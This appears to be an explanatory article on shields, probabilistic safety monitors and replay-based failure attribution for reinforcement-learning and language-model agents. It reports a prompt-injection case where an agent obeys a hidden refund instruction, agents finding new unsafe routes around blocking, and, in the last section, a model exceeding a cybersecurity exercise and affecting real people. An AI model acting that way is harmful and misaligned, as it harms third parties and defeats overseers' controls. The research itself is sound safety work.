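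Galesloot and colleagues used only records that a previous policy had produced, and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. Shields helped most when data were scarce. In a version of Pac-Man with 118,000 states, the worst 1 per cent of shielded runs scored better on average than the unshielded runs did overall. In a game about crossing a frozen lake, shielded agents with little data avoided the holes but never reached the other side.

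Caution becomes a bigger problem when the agent has to collect the data itself. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an action leads to an unsafe state with a probability between 10 and 30 per cent, and the limit is 20 per cent. A robust shield blocks the action because it uses the upper figure, while an optimistic shield uses the lower figure and allows it. If the shield blocks the action, the agent never learns whether the true probability is 10 or 30 per cent, so it cannot tell a dangerous action from an unfamiliar one.

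In one test of shields learned from data, an agent collects rewards near a gravity well that may pull it in. The learned shield was recalculated every 1,000 training episodes as data came in. The final policy was unsafe in 99.2 per cent of episodes without a shield, 4.5 per cent with a shield that used the true transition probabilities, and 3.9 per cent with the learned shield. The learned shield's extra caution reduced the reward to 8.3, compared with 19.9 for the shield with the true probabilities.

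Robust shields were not always safer, however. In a task where the agent had to avoid another aircraft, it found a mediocre route early and flew it often. The ranges along that route narrowed, which made it look safer than routes with little data, so the shield kept the agent on it. Optimistic shields allowed more exploration and could lead to safer policies.

The distance a shield looks ahead also mattered. In a task where one of two roads carries a delayed risk, shields that looked up to 75 steps ahead let the agent take the dangerous road, and 40.1 per cent of episodes were unsafe. With 100 steps, no episodes were unsafe. More accurate probabilities would not have helped the shields that looked fewer steps ahead, because the danger lay beyond the steps they covered.

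To keep learning possible, Brorholt and colleagues let the agent ignore the shield at random in 5 per cent of steps and choose among all its actions. This is acceptable in a simulator, but at a real crossing engineers would have to get the same information another way, such as through test stops in front of a dummy.

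## Applying the model to language-model agents

An engineer needs a list of states to estimate transition probabilities, but an agent built on a language model does not come with one. Such an agent works in a loop. The model reads a text containing its instructions and a record of what has happened so far, then writes an action, such as a web search, a file edit or a payment. Other software carries out the action and adds the result to the text, which the model reads before choosing again.

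### What the states and actions would be

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes one run of a language-model agent in a form close to an MDP. The state s_k is everything the model reads before step k: its standing instructions, the descriptions of its tools and all the messages so far. The action a_k is what the model writes, sampled from its policy π(· | s_k). Any tool result becomes part of the next state, and a user-supplied function scores the final outcome between 0 and 1. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of language-model agents in much the same way, with one agent acting at each step and a transition probability P(s′ | s, a).

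A language-model agent can be described as a Markov decision process whose state is the text so far, but nobody could fill in the table of transition probabilities. If a text is 1,000 tokens (word fragments) long and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts, compared with 120,000 states in the crosswalk model. Real agents often read far longer texts. Because the state contains the whole history, the Markov property holds almost automatically, but a run never returns to a state it has left. An investigator who sees each state only once can't estimate the probabilities by counting how often one state follows another.

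The text is also only part of the state. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) separates the history the agent sees from the state of its surroundings (such as files and databases) and the state of the running software (such as open connections and the position of its random-number generator). The agent sees only the history, so a POMDP describes it better than an MDP does. Logs usually leave out much of the rest. For example, a log may record that a website returned an error but not why.

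An investigator also cannot write down the policy. Shah notes that a language model on a shared server can give different answers to the same text, even at the setting that should make it always choose its most likely next token, because rounding errors depend on how many requests the server handles together. The mathematics still applies, because it allows policies that choose at random, but the investigator has to estimate the policy by running the language model many times.

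### Reducing a run to a few symbolic states

Most safety questions depend on very little of this detail. Suppose a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Checking this rule requires only three yes-or-no facts: whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the ten minutes have passed. These give at most eight states, however long the robot's text has become.

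In *PROBGUARD*, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026) build a safety monitor this way. Their program, ProbGuard, converts recorded runs into sequences of such symbolic states and counts the transitions between them. In their kitchen example, 31 of 184 transitions from "stove off, robot in the kitchen" led to the stove being on, a probability of about 0.17. ProbGuard also adds 1 to the count of every physically possible transition. If a state has two possible successors and one never followed in 30 visits, that successor gets a probability of 1/32 instead of 0.

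The result is a Markov chain. While the agent works, ProbGuard looks up the current symbolic state, uses PRISM to calculate the probability that the agent will stay safe from there, and raises an alarm if this probability falls below a threshold θ. It can then stop the agent or add a warning to the text the model reads. For rules with a deadline, such as moving off within ten seconds of a green light, it adds a countdown to the state, so the chain needs no memory of when the light changed.

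Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks, with a robot that ran on the language model GPT-4o-mini. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Response to an alarm | θ | Unsafe runs (%) | Tasks completed (%) | Unsafe runs per 100 completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6 | 59.4 | 68 |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.2 | 49.0 | 60 |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4 | 41.1 | 52 |
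| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.2 | 20.3 | 26 |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6 | 10.4 | 25 |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1 | 47.7 | 29 |

Raising the stopping threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 halves the unsafe runs, but it also halves the completed tasks, so the robot is mostly doing less. Warning the robot works better. Compared with the strictest stopping rule, the ratio of unsafe runs to completed tasks is almost as low, and the robot completes more than four times as many tasks.

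The second test used a driving simulator whose controller combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. ProbGuard gave a warning before every violation. At θ = 0.3 it raised no false alarms on safe runs, and its average warning time ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds across seven scenarios and was under a second in three of them. At θ = 0.7 the longest average warning time was 38.66 seconds, but the false-alarm rate was 100 per cent, so a warning did not distinguish unsafe runs from safe ones.

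Each chain came from only 30 recorded runs. Guaranteeing the household predictions to within 0.1, with 95 per cent confidence, would have required between 530 and about 100,000 runs. That guarantee covers only errors from having too few runs. If the symbolic states omit something that affects what happens next, the Markov property fails and more runs will not correct the resulting errors.

Evidence of this kind is still limited. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of language-model agents. Model checking was the most common algorithmic basis, and monitoring during a run was the most mature way to enforce a rule. But they quote a 65 per cent fall in unsafe behaviour from monitoring, which is ProbGuard's own household result with warnings. They gave seven of the field's nine main claims the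 lowest grade of certainty.

### What the chain averages away

Suppose a language model drives the cart and brakes in Near half the time. A chain learned from its runs gives the transition from Near to Hit a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. A cart without brakes produces the same chain on a road where 60 per cent of such approaches end in a collision. The first cart could have had any collision risk from 0.4 to 0.8, so its scope of agency in Near is 0.4, while the second cart's scope is 0. No calculation on the chain can distinguish the two carts, because the chain averages over the agent's choices.

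An alarm does not need this information, since it only has to predict what will happen. But the prediction assumes that the agent keeps behaving as it did before. If a warning makes the language model brake, the risk falls to 0.4 while the chain's estimate stays at 0.6. Dantas and colleagues report a more serious case in a study of agents that carried out transactions. Blocking 94 per cent of the unsafe actions left fewer than 5 per cent of tasks completed both safely and correctly in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe routes. A chain learned before the blocking began would contain few of those routes.

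Counting transitions separately for each action would instead give an MDP. This MDP covers only the actions the agent took, and it can be badly wrong even about those. Suppose half the roads are icy, and the chances of a collision in Near are as follows.

| Road | Going | Braking |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Icy | 1 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The averages match the cart's usual table. Now suppose that the language model has read the weather report and brakes only on ice, while the symbolic state Near does not include whether there is ice. In the records, 70 per cent of the visits with braking will have ended in a collision, against 60 per cent of those without it. Braking will then look more dangerous, although it is safer with or without ice.

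Adding ice to the state solves this case. But a language model's choice can depend on any sentence in a very long text, so an engineer who defines eight or sixteen symbolic states has to guess which sentences matter.

### Running the agent again from a chosen step

Replay doesn't require a list of states. An investigator goes back to a recorded step, changes something, lets the agent continue from there, and repeats this enough times to estimate the chance of the outcome. Shah's tool, Causal Agent Replay, can resample the model's action, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history, or substitute a different model from that step on.

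Shah's main example is a customer-service agent that reads a message containing a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The failure comes from the decision, though the next step, which issues the money, is the more obvious one to blame. To find the step responsible, the tool resamples one action at a time from the same model and measures how often the run still ends badly.

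Redrawing any early choice can make it appear responsible for an outcome that depended on a later choice, because the later choice is redrawn too. In the cart example, suppose the language model always goes in Far and goes half the time in Near, and that in the recorded run it went both times and hit someone. Redrawing its choice in Near gives a 0.6 chance of a collision. Redrawing its choice in Far also gives 0.6, because the model goes again, arrives in Near and makes a fresh choice there. The chance falls from 1 to 0.6 in both cases, although the choice in Far never changed.

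Shah's remedy is to blame the latest step whose redrawing has a statistically clear effect, which is the last point at which a new decision could still rescue the run. For the cart, this should be Near. But some of the fall from 1 to 0.6 is due to the road, because the cart would hit the person only 80 per cent of the time if it repeated both of its original actions. Shah's demonstrations avoid this problem by using imitation tools that give reproducible results. On a real road, 0.8 would be a fairer starting point than 1.

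The rule fails when two steps cause a failure jointly. One of Shah's tests is an artificial run that ends badly only if two steps both go wrong, and the figures imply that each goes wrong with probability 0.3 when redrawn. Redrawing the first step also redraws the second and leaves a 0.09 chance of failure, an effect of 0.91. Redrawing only the second leaves 0.3, an effect of 0.7. The two effects add up to 1.61, more than the 0.91 that the steps can account for together, and the rule blames only the second step. Shah therefore also calculates the Shapley value, treating the steps as the participants:

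½ · (0.3 − 0.09) + ½ · (1 − 0.3) = 0.455.

Each step should get 0.455, and the tool's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45.

For the cart, the Shapley value gives 0 to the choice in Far and 0.2 to the choice in Near. Yet if the investigator forces the cart to brake in Far and then lets the model drive, the chance of a collision falls to 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, whereas forcing it to brake in Near lowers the chance only to 0.4. Far is therefore the better place to intervene, even though its Shapley value is 0. Redrawing an action measures how much the outcome depends on randomness in the model's choices, and in Far the model always makes the same choice. For an agent that always took the most harmful action, redrawing would show no effect at any step.

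Forcing actions and substituting models come closer to measuring what the agent could have done. Testing different policies gives a lower bound on the scope of agency, because the full range of possible collision probabilities is at least as wide as the range found. If a careful model takes over in Near and hits the person 40 per cent of the time, and a reckless one does so 80 per cent of the time, the scope there is at least 0.4, ignoring sampling error. By the formula that Galesloot and colleagues use, 50 replays of each model leave a margin of 0.19 on both figures, so the scope might be as low as 0.02. With 200 replays of each, it would be at least 0.2. The investigator must also decide whether a more capable model belongs in the comparison set, since the original agent may have been unable to do what its substitute did.

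*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) proposes a related measurement, the value of a partial run, and uses it to decide when to abandon an attempt and restart. If this value is the chance of success from the end of the partial run under the agent's own policy, it is one of the three numbers in the intention quotient. The other two, the highest and lowest chances of success, have to come from other policies.

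Shah has validated the tool only on two small artificial models with known answers. Real tools with side effects are outside its scope, since a bank can repeat a simulated refund two hundred times but can't do the same with a real one.

### Asking another model to read the log

Reading the log takes much less work than running the agent again, and many methods use a language model to identify from the log which step caused the failure. This is hard because, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out, an agent can fail without any error message, and a bad early decision may have no visible effect until many steps later.

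The usual test is Who&When, a collection of failed runs by teams of language-model agents. For each run, experts marked the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the best results in the original 2025 study were 53.5 per cent for naming the right agent and 14.2 per cent for the right step. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports how much later methods have improved on this. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each method named the exact step.

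| Method | 58 runs by a hand-built team | 126 runs by automatically built teams |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.2 | 19.1 |
| One question about the whole log | 5.2 | 15.9 |
| AgenTracer, a model trained for the task | 20.7 | 37.3 |
| CHIEF, which turns the log into a causal graph | 29.3 | 45.6 |
| EMFA, which traces how errors spread | 32.8 | 50.0 |

EMFA is Liao and colleagues' own method, and its lead over CHIEF in the first column is two runs out of 58. For the second column, Wang, Wu and colleagues, who developed CHIEF, report 52.0 per cent, which would put CHIEF ahead. The best methods still miss the step in about half of the runs in the second column and about two-thirds of those in the first.

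Both methods include a stage that their developers call counterfactual, but in EMFA's, a language model only judges whether repairing a step would have made the run succeed, and nobody repairs the step and reruns the agents. The experts' labels are also judgements made from reading the log, so the table measures how often a model agrees with the experts.

Some of that agreement may have little to do with causes. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) identifies the position of the marked step as the main source of misleading scores and proposes counting only the improvement over a guess based on position. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) gives an example from another benchmark, Aegis. Labelling every agent as faulty scored as well as GPT-4.1 on one common measure, but 19 percentage points worse on a measure that required naming exactly the right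 set of agents.

The labels in Who&When Pro, a larger successor, come from experiments. According to *ReCast* (2026), the developers took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept the runs that failed as a result. This produced 12,326 failed runs with a known cause. But inserted errors may be easier to spot than an agent's own. *Auditing Failure Attribution* found that, on a benchmark with both kinds of error, a simple classifier reading one turn at a time did better than GPT-4.1 on inserted errors but worse on natural ones.

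Reading the log is still useful. *VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) has a language model check the whole run against a list of possible errors before it looks for the agent responsible. This can reveal contradictions between agents that no single agent's messages would show. An investigator could then test the leading suspects by replay.

### Checking that the replay matches the original

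Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that nobody should attribute an agent's failure to something in its history from a log alone, because a reader cannot distinguish a cause from something that merely accompanied the failure. They cite a well-known classification of failures that includes faulty checking of results, which also appeared frequently in successful runs. In their own analysis of a safety benchmark, replies from online services carried the harmful content in 84.9 per cent of the runs where an attack worked. That makes such replies look especially dangerous, but they also carried it in 84.6 per cent of the test tasks.

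The alternative is to freeze a run at some point, change only what the agent sees, and let it continue. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe four kinds of change:

- repairing an earlier error in the history;
- attributing the same words to a different source, such as the user instead of the agent itself;
- replacing the history with harmless text of equal length;
- inserting an error that did not occur.

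The changed history must still match the state of the environment. If the agent deleted a file and the investigator removes only the deletion from its history, the agent will find the file missing with no record of anyone deleting it. To measure the full effect of the deletion, the investigator has to restart from before it happened.

A replay is also not useful unless it restores the original situation, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no reported measurements of whether existing methods, including Shah's, do this. They ran such a test on 24 saved states of an environment in which tools failed at random, with a fixed program in place of the language model. Restored copies of the same state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The saved states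 did not include the position of the random-number generator. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored that as well, the copies matched the original run in all 24 states.

The final score was the same in every case, so checking outcomes would have missed the problem. Comparing the copies with one another would also have missed it, because they all started from the same wrong position. Only a comparison with the original run, or with a state rebuilt by repeating all of that run's steps, revealed the difference.

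Estimating the chance of an outcome by replaying a run requires only that the restored runs have the right probabilities. Finding out what would have happened with the same luck also requires the same random numbers. Software can record those numbers, but the answer still depends on how the program assigns them to tools. Suppose a tool fails whenever the generator produces a number below 0.05, and the next two numbers are 0.60 and 0.03. In the recorded run, the agent makes a search, which works, and then a payment, which fails. If it had skipped the search, the payment would have used 0.60 and succeeded, but only because both tools take their numbers from the same list. If each tool had its own list, skipping the search would not have affected the payment.

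### An incident replayed in simulation

Investigators have already used replays after a real incident. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, was testing how well agents could carry out a cybersecurity exercise. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the company's model Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. The model had internet access and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic uses in its generally released models. AISI (2026) reports that the most serious attempt caused no real-world harm.

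The model left the exercise in 9 of 43 runs. If the runs were alike, its chance of doing so was about 0.21, with a Clopper-Pearson interval of 0.10 to 0.36. It stayed within the exercise in the other 34 runs, which suggests that it could have done so in the nine as well. This is not proof, because the 34 runs may never have reached a state where leaving looked useful. Settling the question would require replaying the nine runs from the states just before the model left.

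In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the test as a simulation to find out why the model acted as it did. As in the original incident, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. Someone reading only the log might conclude that this belief caused the behaviour. Under a definition of blame that starts from the agent's beliefs, the belief would also partly excuse the model.

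The replays are evidence against that explanation. The model often acted the same way even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was especially pronounced in Mythos 5.

The replays really were simulations, so a model that suspected this while acting may still have been guided by that belief. Its answers to direct questions make this less likely but don't rule it out, because a question adds to the text the model reads and so puts it in a different state. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful conduct as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.
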